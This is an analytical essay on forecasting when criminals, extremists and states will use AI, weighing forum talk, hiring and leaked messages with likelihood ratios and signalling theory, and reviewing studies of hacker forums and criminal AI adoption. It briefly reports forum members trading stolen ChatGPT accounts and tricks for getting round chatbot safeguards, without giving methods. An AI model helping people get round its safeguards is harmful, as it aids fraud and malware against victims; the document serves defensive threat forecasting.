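# Using adversaries' own expectations to forecast AI misuse

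## What adversaries' expectations are and how a forecast can use them

Forecasts of AI misuse estimate when adversaries (criminals, extremist groups and state programmes that intend harm) will begin to use AI in earnest. Most of the evidence behind these forecasts is about the technology, especially how new AI models perform in tests. Adversaries' own behaviour is also evidence. They argue about AI on forums, write about it in military journals, hire people who know it, and buy and build tools, all of which helps show when they expect AI to be worth using. Intelligence services have long read their opponents' plans in this way, but how well the method works for AI is an open question.

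The forecaster wants to know by what date a given kind of actor will use AI in real operations for a given purpose. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency for defence against hacking, made a forecast of roughly this form in its announcement *Cyber chief* (2026). It expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. According to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026), the actors are criminals and states, including China and Russia. A forecaster would do better to give each kind of actor its own date, because a ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, gets hold of technology in a different way from a foreign intelligence service.

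### Why a capability test does not give a date

On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in response to a test result. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but not of when a ransomware gang will use them for similar attacks. A gang would first have to want the model, find it better than its existing methods, and be able to get it, pay for it and fit it into its operations.

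Drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) call laboratory demonstrations "a poor guide to actual adoption pathways" among cybercriminals in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. They compare them to Rowhammer, a highly complex attack on computer memory that works in the laboratory but that criminals mostly don't use. Experienced researchers with good equipment can do things that a forum member cannot, and even a feasible technique may not help a criminal business. Old, pre-made scripts often cost less and already fit the way a gang works.

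They also borrow from earlier research a curve of six stages that a criminal use of technology must pass through. First, the right preconditions must exist, and then someone must overcome the barriers to entry, such as the skill required. The next three stages are possible paths from experiment to scale, bottlenecks along those paths, and absent or ineffective defenders. The last is saturation, when competitors use up the supply of victims or other resources. A capability test is relevant mainly to the beginning of this curve.

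Their evidence predates the autumn of 2026, when attacks using AI increased, but the order of events that year tends to support them. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The gap remained on 3 November, when *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) described surging discoveries of software flaws without a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency attributed this largely to the wide availability of hacking software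 together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Tests of the strongest model don't measure the price of AI or the availability of hacking software, which both had a large part in the timing.

### Who gives signals, and of what kind

Adversaries fall into three classes, which differ in how they get technology and whom they talk to. Cybercriminals work mostly for money. Hughes and colleagues compare them to a crowd of small start-ups that do almost no research of their own but are skilled at adapting what industry and governments have developed. In an assessment that runs to 2027, the NCSC likewise expected most threat groups below the top tier to use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. The public release of a cheap model may matter more to such groups than any breakthrough.

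Hostile state bodies are intelligence services, armed forces and their contractors. They can pay for research, plan over years and keep most of this work secret, and they routinely mislead foreign observers. Extremist groups use or promote violence for a political or religious cause. They usually have much less money than states, and much of what they publish is meant to recruit sympathisers or frighten everyone else.

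An adversary signal is anything observable that reveals what one of these actors expects of AI. Some signals are statements to the outside world: a threat, a manifesto, or a military's doctrine, which is its official account of how it intends to fight. Others are discussions among members, who want something from one another, such as advice, customers or standing. Hiring and purchases are also signals, visible in job advertisements, procurement notices and market listings, as are the tools that adversaries build or put up for sale. The NCSC's two-year forecast is a defender's judgement rather than an adversary signal, though it may rest on such signals.

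Any signal may reveal an intention, a belief about the technology or a capacity, and analysts make mistakes when they confuse the three. Suppose a fraudster writes on a forum that cloned voices will soon fool every bank. The post is evidence of a belief, weaker evidence that the writer intends to defraud banks this way, and no evidence that the writer can. A job advertisement for someone who can adapt language models is evidence of an intention, and also suggests that the advertiser doesn't have the capacity yet. A working tool on a seized computer establishes capacity, at least for whoever built it.

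The NCSC assesses in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue it. If that is right, a forecaster learns little about AI from a criminal group's stated aims, because the group had the same aims before. The group's beliefs about AI are more informative, even when they are wrong, though they are a better guide to what it will attempt than to whether it will succeed. A group that overrates AI will try it early and fail, and one that underrates it will adopt it late.

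### Operational usefulness and lead time

AI is operationally useful to an adversary when the adversary uses it in real operations because it makes them cheaper, faster, larger or newly possible. Trying it out or talking about it is not enough. The operations don't have to be novel. The attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses, and Martin quotes the agency as finding no new capability in the tools. The attacks still meet the definition because AI made the attackers faster and more persistent and lowered their costs.

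In an invented example, a gang runs romance scams, courting victims online and then asking them for money. In March, members discuss whether a chatbot could write to victims in languages that nobody in the gang speaks. In May, one of them tries it and gives up because the messages are unconvincing. A better model comes out in September, and by October each worker keeps up three times as many courtships as before. AI becomes operationally useful to the gang in October. Lead time is the time between a signal and the first operational use it pointed to, so the March discussion has a lead time of seven months.

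Lead time is hard to measure because nobody outside the gang sees the first use in October. Investigators learn of it later, from a victim's complaint, a banned account or a leaked log, and if they date the first use by its discovery, they overestimate the lead time. The gang might also have started quietly and talked about it afterwards, in which case the talk gave no warning. Many discussions also lead nowhere. Hughes and colleagues note that most criminal experiments with technology take a long time to mature and that many fail before they reach any scale. An analyst who averages lead times only over the signals that came true learns how early those signals were, but not how many others were false alarms.

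### What a signal does to a probability

To count the false alarms as well, a forecaster needs a rule for how far a signal should move an estimate. The CIA experimented with one in the 1960s. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account by an analyst who took part, gives it in its simplest form, which in words is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(signal if the event is coming) / P(signal if it is not)

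The prior odds are the odds of the event before the analyst considers the signal. A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often such events happen in comparable cases. The posterior odds are the odds after the analyst has considered the signal. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the signal is if the event is coming than if it is not. In Zlotnick's example, the signal is foreign troops moving to a border. If the analyst thinks this move is twice as likely when a war is coming as when it is not, the ratio is 2.

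Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a certain kind of gang will use AI for a certain fraud by the end of next year. The forecaster then sees a signal that is three times as likely if the gang will do this as if it won't. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose that 10 of 100 comparable gangs will go on to use AI in time, and that the signal appears in 60% of those 10 and 20% of the other 90, a ratio of 3. It then appears in 6 gangs that will use AI and 18 that will not. The signal therefore raises the probability from 10% to 25% (6 out of 24), but it is still a false alarm three times out of four.

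The rule requires the analyst to consider how often the signal would appear without the event, which is easy to forget. Forum members get excited in the week after any famous model comes out, whether or not they ever use it, so their excitement has a ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the forecast. A signal that an adversary may have planted to mislead also needs a lower ratio, because a planted signal would appear without the event.

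### Cheap talk and costly signals

A signal's cost to the adversary is one of the better guides to its ratio. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker nothing to make, whether true or false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes this as one extreme, where listeners cannot verify the information and the speaker can lie without direct cost. At the other extreme, listeners can verify what they hear, so the speaker can withhold information but not lie about it. Most real communication falls in between.

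Cheap talk can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't, and a listener whose response affects them both. In equilibrium, the speaker in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. In the most informative equilibrium, the listener learns more when the two parties' interests are closer.

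Consider a similar example with invented numbers. A seller knows how many months it will take before a criminal tool works, while the buyer considers any figure from 0 to 24 equally likely. The seller wants the buyer to expect the tool three months earlier than the truth. The buyer can't rely on an exact date, because the buyer would correct for the exaggeration and the seller would then exaggerate more. But suppose the seller says only "within 18 months" or "later than that", and the buyer plans for the middle of the interval, month 9 or month 21. If the true figure is 18, the seller wants the buyer to expect month 15, which is halfway between the two. If the tool will be ready sooner, the seller prefers to say "within 18 months", and if it will be ready later, the seller prefers the other statement, so the seller gains nothing by lying. If the seller wanted the buyer to expect the tool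 six or more months too early, no cutoff would remove the incentive to lie, and the buyer would learn nothing.

The dividing line falls at 18 months, so the optimistic statement covers a range of dates three times as wide as the pessimistic one. When a speaker profits from others expecting AI soon, a forecaster therefore learns little from a promise that it will come soon and much more from an admission of delay. This seems a useful rule for interpreting criminals' sales claims.

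According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the subject, talk can reveal everything when speaker and listener want the same thing, but reveals nothing when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A government that threatens an enemy in public is closer to the second case. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders publicly gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, shortly before American photographs confirmed the missiles there. Gang members who ask each other for advice are closer to the first case, and a forecaster who overhears them benefits from candour not meant for outsiders. For propaganda, Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, recommends that the analyst consider why someone made a statement, rather than whether it is true.

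Acts are harder to fake than words, a distinction the political scientist Robert Jervis drew in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which Snyder summarises in *Robert Jervis*. Jervis used "signals" more narrowly than above, to mean easily made declarations of intent. He contrasted them with "indices", which are hard to fake because doing so would demand too much of the actor or because they are too much a part of what the actor is. Scholars now speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals".

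*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways in which a signal can be costly. Leaders can tie their hands, by making a commitment before an audience that will punish them for backing down, or sink costs, by spending money in advance, as when they mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but Fearon notes that this logic does not hold in every real case and leaves the reason as a puzzle. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon) provides some evidence that decision-makers read such signals as the theory predicts. In its survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, both kinds of signal changed the members' assessments of resolve. The experiment tested how an audience reads signals, so it does not establish that the signals are honest.

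CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the idea to AI, asking how governments can credibly reveal their intentions and assess those of others. In most criminal hiring, unlike the cases in this literature, the gang advertises because it needs a worker, not to convince a foreign observer of anything. The advertisement is a by-product of that need, so it is closer to one of Jervis's indices than to a message.

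For this reason hiring should in principle count for more than boasting. In an invented example, 90% of gangs that are about to use AI boast about it, and so do 75% of those that are not. The first group is 1.2 times as likely to boast, so a boast raises a 10% forecast to about 12%. Suppose also that 30% of the first group hire an AI specialist but only 5% of the second do, since a salary is an expensive way to show off. The first group is then six times as likely to hire, so a hire raises the same forecast to 40%. Boasting is three times as common as hiring among gangs that are about to use AI, but it is much weaker evidence because the other gangs boast almost as often. The absence of hiring would lower the forecast only to about 8%, because most gangs that are about to use AI never hire a specialist.

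An expensive act can still have more than one possible purpose. Zlotnick describes a large power that moves troops towards a small neighbour after weeks of threats. The move is expensive and the hostility is real, but a government that only wanted to frighten its neighbour into concessions would also move troops, so the likelihood ratio for invasion may be close to 1. Similarly, a gang that hires an AI specialist may want a customer-service chatbot. Some signs of hiring also cost little, because the main expense is the salary. An advertisement that nobody answers costs about as much as a forum post.

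## Does talk on hacker forums come before attacks?

Researchers have collected more data on hacker forums than on any other adversary signal. The archives go back more than twenty years and hold tens of millions of posts, so researchers can compare what forum members discussed with what attackers later did. Nearly all of this work concerns ordinary malware, and most of the data predate criminals' use of AI.

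### How often the talk came first

Paladini, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *You Might Have Known It Earlier*, compared 88 million posts from 34 forums with about 75,000 articles from 16 sources, including security companies' reports, databases of attack code and trade news. Both collections run from January 2002 to April 2023. For each named threat, such as a malicious program or a hacking group, they checked whether the name appeared first on a forum or in an article.

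Many forum posts are about video games, sport and other unrelated topics, so they first trained a language model to keep only posts relevant to security, which left nearly two million. Another model then picked out names in the posts and articles. On test sentences, it scored 82% for posts and 86% for articles, using a measure that penalises both missed and wrong names. Finally, they searched for each name in both collections and subtracted the date of its first forum post from the date of its first article. A positive result means the forum post came first.

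Agent Tesla, a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer, appeared on forums in 2014, about three years before any article mentioned it. The Angler Exploit Kit appeared first in articles, from early 2014, and then in scattered forum posts from 2015. EternalBlue, attack code that the US National Security Agency developed and a hacker group leaked in April 2017, appeared in forums and articles at about the same time.

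Overall, 65% of names appeared on forums first. Some of the matches were ordinary words rather than threats, so the researchers repeated the count with a hand-made list of known malicious programs and groups, and the share was 63%. For names that first appeared on forums in any given year up to 2012, the median delay before an article was between four and nearly nine years, which is too long for the forum mention to help much in deciding when to act.

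After 2012 the lead shrank, and by 2016 the median was negative, so articles usually came first. Paladini and colleagues suggest that police pressure may have weakened the forums, that members may have moved to channels such as Telegram, and that security companies have spent more on watching for threats since 2019. The extra spending can explain only the later part of the decline.

The design of the comparison would also produce some decline by itself. If a name first appeared on a forum in 2004, an article had 19 years to follow it and only two to precede it. For a name from 2021, those numbers are roughly reversed. The median would therefore drift from positive to negative even if the dates in the two collections were unrelated. Relevant posts also outnumber articles by more than twenty to one, which makes any name more likely to appear on a forum first. Finally, an article can appear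 after the first attack, so a post that came before the article may still have come too late to be a warning.

Forum talk about a software flaw usually comes after the flaw has been officially published. Moreno-Vera, Nogueira and colleagues (2023), in *Cream Skimming the Underground*, found 3,037 posts on one large forum that cited a flaw by its official identifier. Most came after publication, by a median of 132 days according to one passage and 69 according to another. The delay is partly inevitable, since nobody can cite an identifier before it exists. Their software also sorted discussions into demonstrations, usable attack code and real attacks with over 99% accuracy, but sorting existing discussions is much easier than forecasting an attack.

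### Why "talk came first" is not "talk predicts"

Every name counted in the 65% figure appeared both on a forum and in an article. A tool that forum members praised for a month but no attacker ever used had no effect on the figure. The figure shows how often talk came first among threats that proved real enough for someone to write about. A forecaster who sees new talk needs to know how often such talk is followed by a threat, which the figure doesn't measure.

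The two can be very different, as in this invented example of two forums:

| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Tools discussed first and reported in attacks later | 65 | 65 |
| Tools reported in attacks first and discussed later | 35 | 35 |
| Tools discussed but never reported in attacks | 35 | 935 |
| Share of real threats that the forum discussed first | 65% | 65% |
| Share of early discussions that an attack report followed | 65% | 6.5% |

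Suppose users on each of two forums discussed 65 of 100 real threats before the attacks, but they discussed 100 new tools in total on forum A and 1,000 on forum B. Paladini and colleagues' method would give both forums the same score. Yet an analyst who raised an alarm at every new tool would be right 65% of the time on forum A and 6.5% of the time on forum B.

Precision is the share of alarms that prove right, and recall is the share of events that an alarm preceded. The 65% from the real forums is a kind of recall, but it overstates recall because it leaves out threats that no forum discussed. A likelihood ratio compares recall with how often the talk appears when no threat is coming, and measuring that requires counting false alarms.

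### Forecasting attacks on a particular company

Some researchers have studied this question using companies' own records of attacks. In *Mining user interaction patterns in the darkweb to predict enterprise cyber incidents*, Sarkar, Almukaynizi and colleagues (2019) tried to forecast the days on which one company, which they call Armstrong, would detect at least one malicious email. They used 53 forums on the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software. No post they found named the company, so they had to base the forecast on the general level and pattern of activity.

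The researchers first identified "experts", meaning users who mentioned flaws in widely discussed products and whose posts drew many replies. They then measured how readily a chain of replies led from the experts to other users, on the theory that experts pay attention when something important is happening. They used a statistical model to estimate the chance of an attack on a given day from about a week of these measurements, ending about a week before that day.

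In a 92-day test, the model had a precision of 44% and a recall of 65%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.53, compared with 0.34 for random guessing. Simply counting the forum discussions each day did nearly as well, at 0.50.

Random guessing is a weak comparison, however. Malicious emails arrived on 32 of the 92 days, so sounding an alarm every day would have had a precision of 35%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.52, almost the same as the model's. The model's figures correspond to correct alarms on about 21 of the 32 attack days and false alarms on about 27 of the 60 quiet days. An alarm was therefore about 1.5 times as likely before an attack day as before a quiet one, so it raises the probability of an attack only from 35% to 44%.

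Sarkar and colleagues also follow one flaw in Microsoft Office through the spring of 2017. Microsoft released a fix on 11 April, forum members began discussing the flaw the next day, and Armstrong recorded a malicious email the day after that. Over 20 days, the model flagged the three attack days in late April but missed the two earlier ones. Its precision was 26%. Attacks occurred on 5 of the 20 days, so an alarm every day would have had a precision of 25%.

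The model did better in weeks with more than five attacks, reaching 70% precision and 63% recall. But the researchers picked those weeks by their attack counts, which a forecaster would not have known in advance. At a second company, the best F1 was 0.60. That company recorded malicious emails on 114 days in about five months, or about three days in four. If the test days resembled the whole period, raising an alarm every day would have given an F1 of about 0.85.

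Forum activity may be more informative before unusually large attacks. *Predicting enterprise cyber incidents using social network analysis* (Sarkar, Almukaynizi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, examined the weeks before three famous incidents of 2017, the WannaCry and Petya attacks and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. In those weeks, the experts took part in more exchanges than other users who mentioned flaws, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The difference was weaker in four randomly chosen weeks. Three incidents chosen for their fame and four ordinary weeks are too few to show how often experts become busy without an attack following.

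Deb, Lerman and Ferrara (2018), in *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment*, instead tested whether the mood of the posts helps predict attacks. They used three methods to score how positive or negative the wording was in about 432,000 posts from 113 forums, and averaged the scores over seven days. They tried to predict malware infections, visits to malicious websites and malicious emails at two defence companies. To do this, they added each forum's scores to a model that forecasts attacks from past ones, and compared the result with the same model without the scores and with several other methods. A warning counted as correct if an attack came close enough to the predicted time, with a limit of 21 to 39 hours depending on the type of attack.

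The study compared forecasts for each of two companies, three types of attack and seven months, which made 42 comparisons. Forecasts based on forum mood did best in 15 of them (36%). In 23 of the other 27, the best forecast came from one of two simple models that used no forum posts. One projected past attacks forward, and the other also allowed for the day of the week.

The results varied widely from month to month. At one company in November 2017, the best mood signal gave 38 warnings for 27 malware infections, with 63% precision and 89% recall. In December, the best mood signal gave 80 warnings for 13 infections. It predicted all 13 infections, but only 16% of its warnings were right, and a method based on counts of malicious activity from a public website had a higher F1 score.

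Even the 15 wins probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers tested up to 339 signals, from 113 forums and three ways of scoring mood, against attacks at delays of 0 to 30 days. That makes more than 10,000 correlations for each type of attack at each company, and some will look strong by chance. The forum with the best signal for malware infections at the first company changed from July to September and again by November, so a forecaster would have had to know in advance which one to trust. The direction of the signal also varied between forums. At the other company, malicious emails tended to come 14 days after a better mood on one forum but 14 days after a worse mood on another. Deb and colleagues also suspect that their results for malicious email at the first company worsened late in the year because some key forums had gone offline.

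### Forecasting which flaws attackers will exploit

Researchers have had more success with a narrower target, predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit. Software makers and security researchers disclose thousands of flaws a year, but attackers exploit only a few, and companies want to know which to fix first. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitraș (2015) tried to identify the exploited flaws from posts on Twitter. Twitter is not a hacker forum, and security companies, system administrators and victims of attacks post there alongside hackers, so the posts are only partly a signal from adversaries.

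Over a year, the study collected 287,717 posts that cited a flaw by its identifier. After excluding older flaws, it found evidence of real attacks on 77 of the remaining 5,865, or 1.3%. A base rate this low makes high precision hard to achieve. A detector that caught 90% of the exploited flaws and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest would find 69 exploited flaws and raise 289 false alarms. Its precision would be 19%, even with a likelihood ratio of 18.

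Some of those false alarms might have been correct warnings. Sabottke and colleagues took their evidence of attacks from the antivirus company Symantec, which sold no product for the Linux operating system and so was less likely to record attacks on it. Their test could therefore count a correct warning about a Linux attack as a false alarm. Any test of a signal against a record of use has this problem, because the record includes only what someone could see.

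They also tried to repeat an older experiment that had predicted which flaws would get a proof of concept (code that demonstrates the flaw), but could not match its reported performance. Dumitraș (2015) attributes this to changes since 2007. People now publish such code on blogs and mailing lists as well as in central databases, and attackers exploit a smaller fraction of flaws. Earlier research had found proofs of concept for over half of the flaws disclosed before 2007, while the Twitter study found public ones for about 7% of its sample. The meaning of a signal can change within a few years, so a likelihood ratio measured in one period may be wrong in the next.

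Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Exploitability*, used a much larger sample of 103,137 flaws, disclosed up to March 2020. They predicted whether anyone would develop a working exploit, even if attackers never used it. Their model drew on technical write-ups and proofs of concept. It had a precision of 86% at a recall of 60%, thirty days after disclosure. The Twitter-based method, which they retrained for the same task, reached 49%, and none of the standard severity scores that companies use exceeded 50% precision at any recall.

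The write-ups and the proofs of concept were the most useful evidence. The existence of a proof of concept was a weak sign on its own, because much of this code only crashes a program. Features of the code, such as its complexity, were far more informative. Among flaws that had such code, these features alone identified half of the exploited ones with 93% precision. The researchers left Twitter posts out of the full model because adding them did not improve it. The posts mostly summarised write-ups that the model already had, and often appeared later.

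Suciu and colleagues did not test posts from hacker forums, which may contain information that public write-ups lack. They also note that Twitter had been more useful for predicting real attacks than for predicting working exploits, which is plausible because victims report attacks there. Forecasters should check whether talk adds anything to the evidence they already have. If forum members are reacting to a public demonstration, a forecaster who has already seen it should barely change their forecast because of the reaction.

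### What carries over to AI

Software flaws are unusually easy to study because each has an official identifier, which lets a researcher match a post to an attack, and security products often record roughly when attackers first exploited the flaw. The point at which AI becomes operationally useful to a kind of criminal has no such identifier or date. A forum member who writes that chatbots are "great for scams" could mean any of a dozen uses, and a victim may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote the message. Two analysts with the same record of use could date the change a year apart, so their lead times for every earlier post would also differ by a year.

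Forum members name particular AI models, so mentions of those models are easy to count, and studies of forum talk about AI have counted them. Each model also has a release date, but that date doesn't show when a gang first relied on the model.

AI misuse also offers far fewer cases than software flaws do. With 103,137 flaws, researchers can train a model on older ones and test it on newer ones. A forecaster of AI misuse may have a few dozen combinations of actor and purpose, and each provides only one data point, when it first becomes useful. That is too few to estimate a likelihood ratio precisely. For general forum chatter, the Armstrong test's figure of 1.5 is a more sensible starting point than the 65% from Paladini and colleagues, though the Armstrong figure comes from a different kind of forecast.

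A forecaster can supply part of what is missing by defining the event before reading the posts, including the actors, the task, the evidence that would count as real use, and the deadline. The deadline matters most for counting false alarms. Suciu and colleagues counted a flaw as unexploited if it had no known exploit after a year. A forum post predicting that AI will "soon" run whole attacks has no deadline, so the prediction can never be counted as wrong unless the forecaster sets one.

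## What cybercriminals have said about AI and what they have done with it

Criminals began to discuss generative AI widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They have mostly talked about using it to deceive people, write malicious code and find software flaws. These uses became practical at different times, so a forum member who doubted all three could be right about one and wrong about another in the same year.

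### 2023 and 2024: curiosity and doubt

Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (November 2023), an early survey by a security company, covers the Russian-language forums Exploit and XSS and the English-language forums Breach Forums and Hackforums. AI was a minor topic. Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts about it, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Many of the AI posts offered stolen ChatGPT accounts or shared tricks for getting round chatbots' safeguards. Members often called the models overrated and unsuitable for writing malware, and some worried about who could read what they typed. A few had written malicious programs with AI, but only as demonstrations, and few, if any, admitted to using AI in a real attack.

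The more professional criminals on Exploit and XSS mainly discussed what AI might do in future, while members of the other two forums were more likely to try it. Sophos suggests that the experienced members considered the technology immature and that the others experimented despite its limits. An analyst who measured readiness by counting experiments would therefore have ranked the less capable criminals as more ready.

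A few members made predictions. One Exploit user noted that the models were only at versions 3 and 4 and thought that "version 5 or 7" would be full AI, but gave no date. A Breach Forums user suggested, also without a date, that criminals would develop their own smaller models and run them offline, where no company could monitor them.

A year later, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported only a small shift. One Russian-language forum had fewer than 150 posts about language models in twelve months, while its section for trading access to hacked networks had more than 600 threads. A handful of criminals had added AI to their tools for sending spam, sifting through data and researching targets. Attempts to write malware with AI were still primitive, and other forum members mocked them.

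The same article mentions in passing that Chinese-language gangs were frequently using AI to write messages and create images for "sha zhu pan" frauds, in which scammers win a victim's trust over weeks before taking their money. AI was probably already useful to those gangs while members of the forums Sophos studied were still calling it overhyped.

### What a ransomware gang said in private

Skilled groups can keep their plans off the forums, so outsiders learn about those plans mainly through leaks. The ransomware gang Black Basta appeared in 2022 and attacked the American hospital group Ascension and the British outsourcing company Capita, among others. In February 2025, someone using the name ExploitWhispers released just under 200,000 of the gang's internal messages from September 2023 to September 2024. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the source could have been someone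 linked to the gang, an independent researcher or a covert police operation. Whoever released the messages may also have left some out.

Abnormal Security's *Exploring Black Basta’s Use of Generative AI to Supercharge Cybercrime* describes leaked messages from April 2024 in which Black Basta's leader shared logins for paid ChatGPT accounts with other members. Abnormal Security concludes that the gang had moved from experimenting with AI to using it in its operations. An analysis of the leak by Trellix, another security company, also covers the gang's use of AI.

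The messages are better evidence than a forum post because the leader made the effort to get the accounts and wasn't trying to impress the public. But a shared login shows only that the leader thought the accounts were worth having. Members might have used them to write to victims or fix code, or they might have hardly used them at all.

The leak also came too late to help forecast whether a major ransomware gang would try ChatGPT, because the leader had shared the logins ten months before outsiders could read about it. Private talk is more candid than public talk, but outsiders usually see it only after a leak, an arrest or a seizure.

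### 2025: larger samples, similar doubts

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied a wider range of forums, including some that admit only invited or vetted members. They used the archive of Flare Systems, the threat intelligence company where Paquette works. They asked the company's AI search tool how people discussed AI and its malicious uses, and it returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. The researchers kept 163 of these, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. They rated about 40% of the conversations as technically basic and 32% as expert.

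The most common theme, making up 24% of the coded passages, was how to use mainstream AI products for crime. Concerns about AI made up almost 18%, and half of these were doubts about its value. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals were still at a stage of "experimental curiosity" and that only a small core of innovators had real expertise. Members saw more promise in using AI for fraud than for malware.

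Some of the doubters stood to lose work to AI. In April 2025 one malware programmer argued that good malware still required advanced technical knowledge, then admitted to "probably trying to protect my job". People who sell hand-written malware have a reason to disparage AI, so forecasters should give more weight to sellers who say AI is already good enough to replace them.

Other members sounded much further along in adopting AI. In March 2025, several Exploit users asked for a forum section on AI. One called AI "already an integral part of our work", and another complained that the forum was falling behind. Exploit then created the section. These users' claims are somewhat more believable because they weren't selling anything, but they offered no proof.

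Dupont and colleagues warn that members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, and that some posts probably come from security analysts posing as criminals. They also left out conversations about fake sexual images as peripheral to their question, although making such images was one of the earliest uses of AI to become practical. Hughes and colleagues quote an advertisement from spring 2023 for a service that made fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each.

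Hughes and colleagues conducted the largest study of criminals' discussions of AI. They searched their archive for AI-related words and kept the 97,895 threads that began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Software grouped the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely. Of these, 300 came from a random sample and 300 from a sample spread across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern coding or hacking with AI. One of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

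The threads that the model picked were longer and more obviously about AI, but they were not representative. They made up less than 3% of the total, and the random samples contained common uses of AI that did not appear among them. Hughes and colleagues would have overestimated the importance of AI coding if they had relied on the model alone. Any study that starts by using a search tool to find malicious uses of AI, as Dupont and colleagues' did, could have the same problem.

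They found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts. Experienced programmers saved some time, mostly on ordinary code. Cybercriminals discussed chatbots advertised for crime at length, but there was no significant evidence of success with them. AI had made more difference to social media bots, some romance scams and spam websites that earn advertising money, all of which criminals had automated heavily before ChatGPT.

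This conclusion rests partly on what forum members did not post. Hughes and colleagues reason that if AI had transformed hacking, members would be selling tools based on it and sharing guides, as they have with earlier methods. The argument is stronger because the researchers did find plenty of members swapping detailed advice where AI helped, as with spam websites.

However, criminals can also discuss a use of AI less because they have learned how to do it. Threads about automatic article writing peaked early and then declined steadily, which the researchers interpret as meaning that the methods had matured and members no longer needed to ask about them. Talk about criminal chatbots also declined, but those products had disappointed. A forecaster can't tell from a falling thread count alone whether criminals have given up on a use of AI or mastered it.

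From mid-2025, members increasingly worried about losing work to AI. Much of the worry was about the legitimate programming that many of them do for a living. One complained that so many people were building websites with AI that freelance work had dried up. Hughes and colleagues suggest that unemployment among programmers could eventually push more skilled people into crime, so the fear may matter to a forecaster even though it is weak evidence of what criminals can do with AI.

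The sample covers only forums that anyone can join, and the researchers set out to study this underground rather than organised crime groups or states. It also ends in December 2025, and the researchers said a major innovation was possible in 2026.

### From hackers to fraudsters on Dread

If criminals in one community take up AI before those in another, talk in the first might give early warning about the second. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern on Dread, a dark web forum similar to Reddit. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities between February 2018 and January 2026, and ordered the communities by when a fraud might need them, from hacking tools to money laundering. They then searched for 32 AI-related expressions, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

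| Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen cards and card skimming | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods and refund fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Bank fraud | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community produced 62% of all mentions of AI. It had discussed AI occasionally since 2018 and did so much more after ChatGPT came out. The bank-fraud community first mentioned AI in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the laundering community first did so in February 2025, 27 months after the release. Sundriyal and colleagues offer these delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning a forecaster could get by watching the hackers.

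The estimates rest on only 3 mentions of AI in the first community and 5 in the second. These are also the two smallest communities in the table, so any rare subject is likely to first appear late. Even if their members had mentioned AI as often as the card thieves did, there would have been only about 6 mentions in the first and 11 in the second.

The bank-fraud delay could easily be due to chance. The data run for 38 months after ChatGPT's release, and three mentions placed at random in those months would all fall after the 18th month about one time in seven. The laundering community's five mentions, if independent, would all fall after the 27th month only about one time in 500. But all five were comments, and several may belong to a single conversation. If all five do, they count as one event, which would fall that late more than one time in four.

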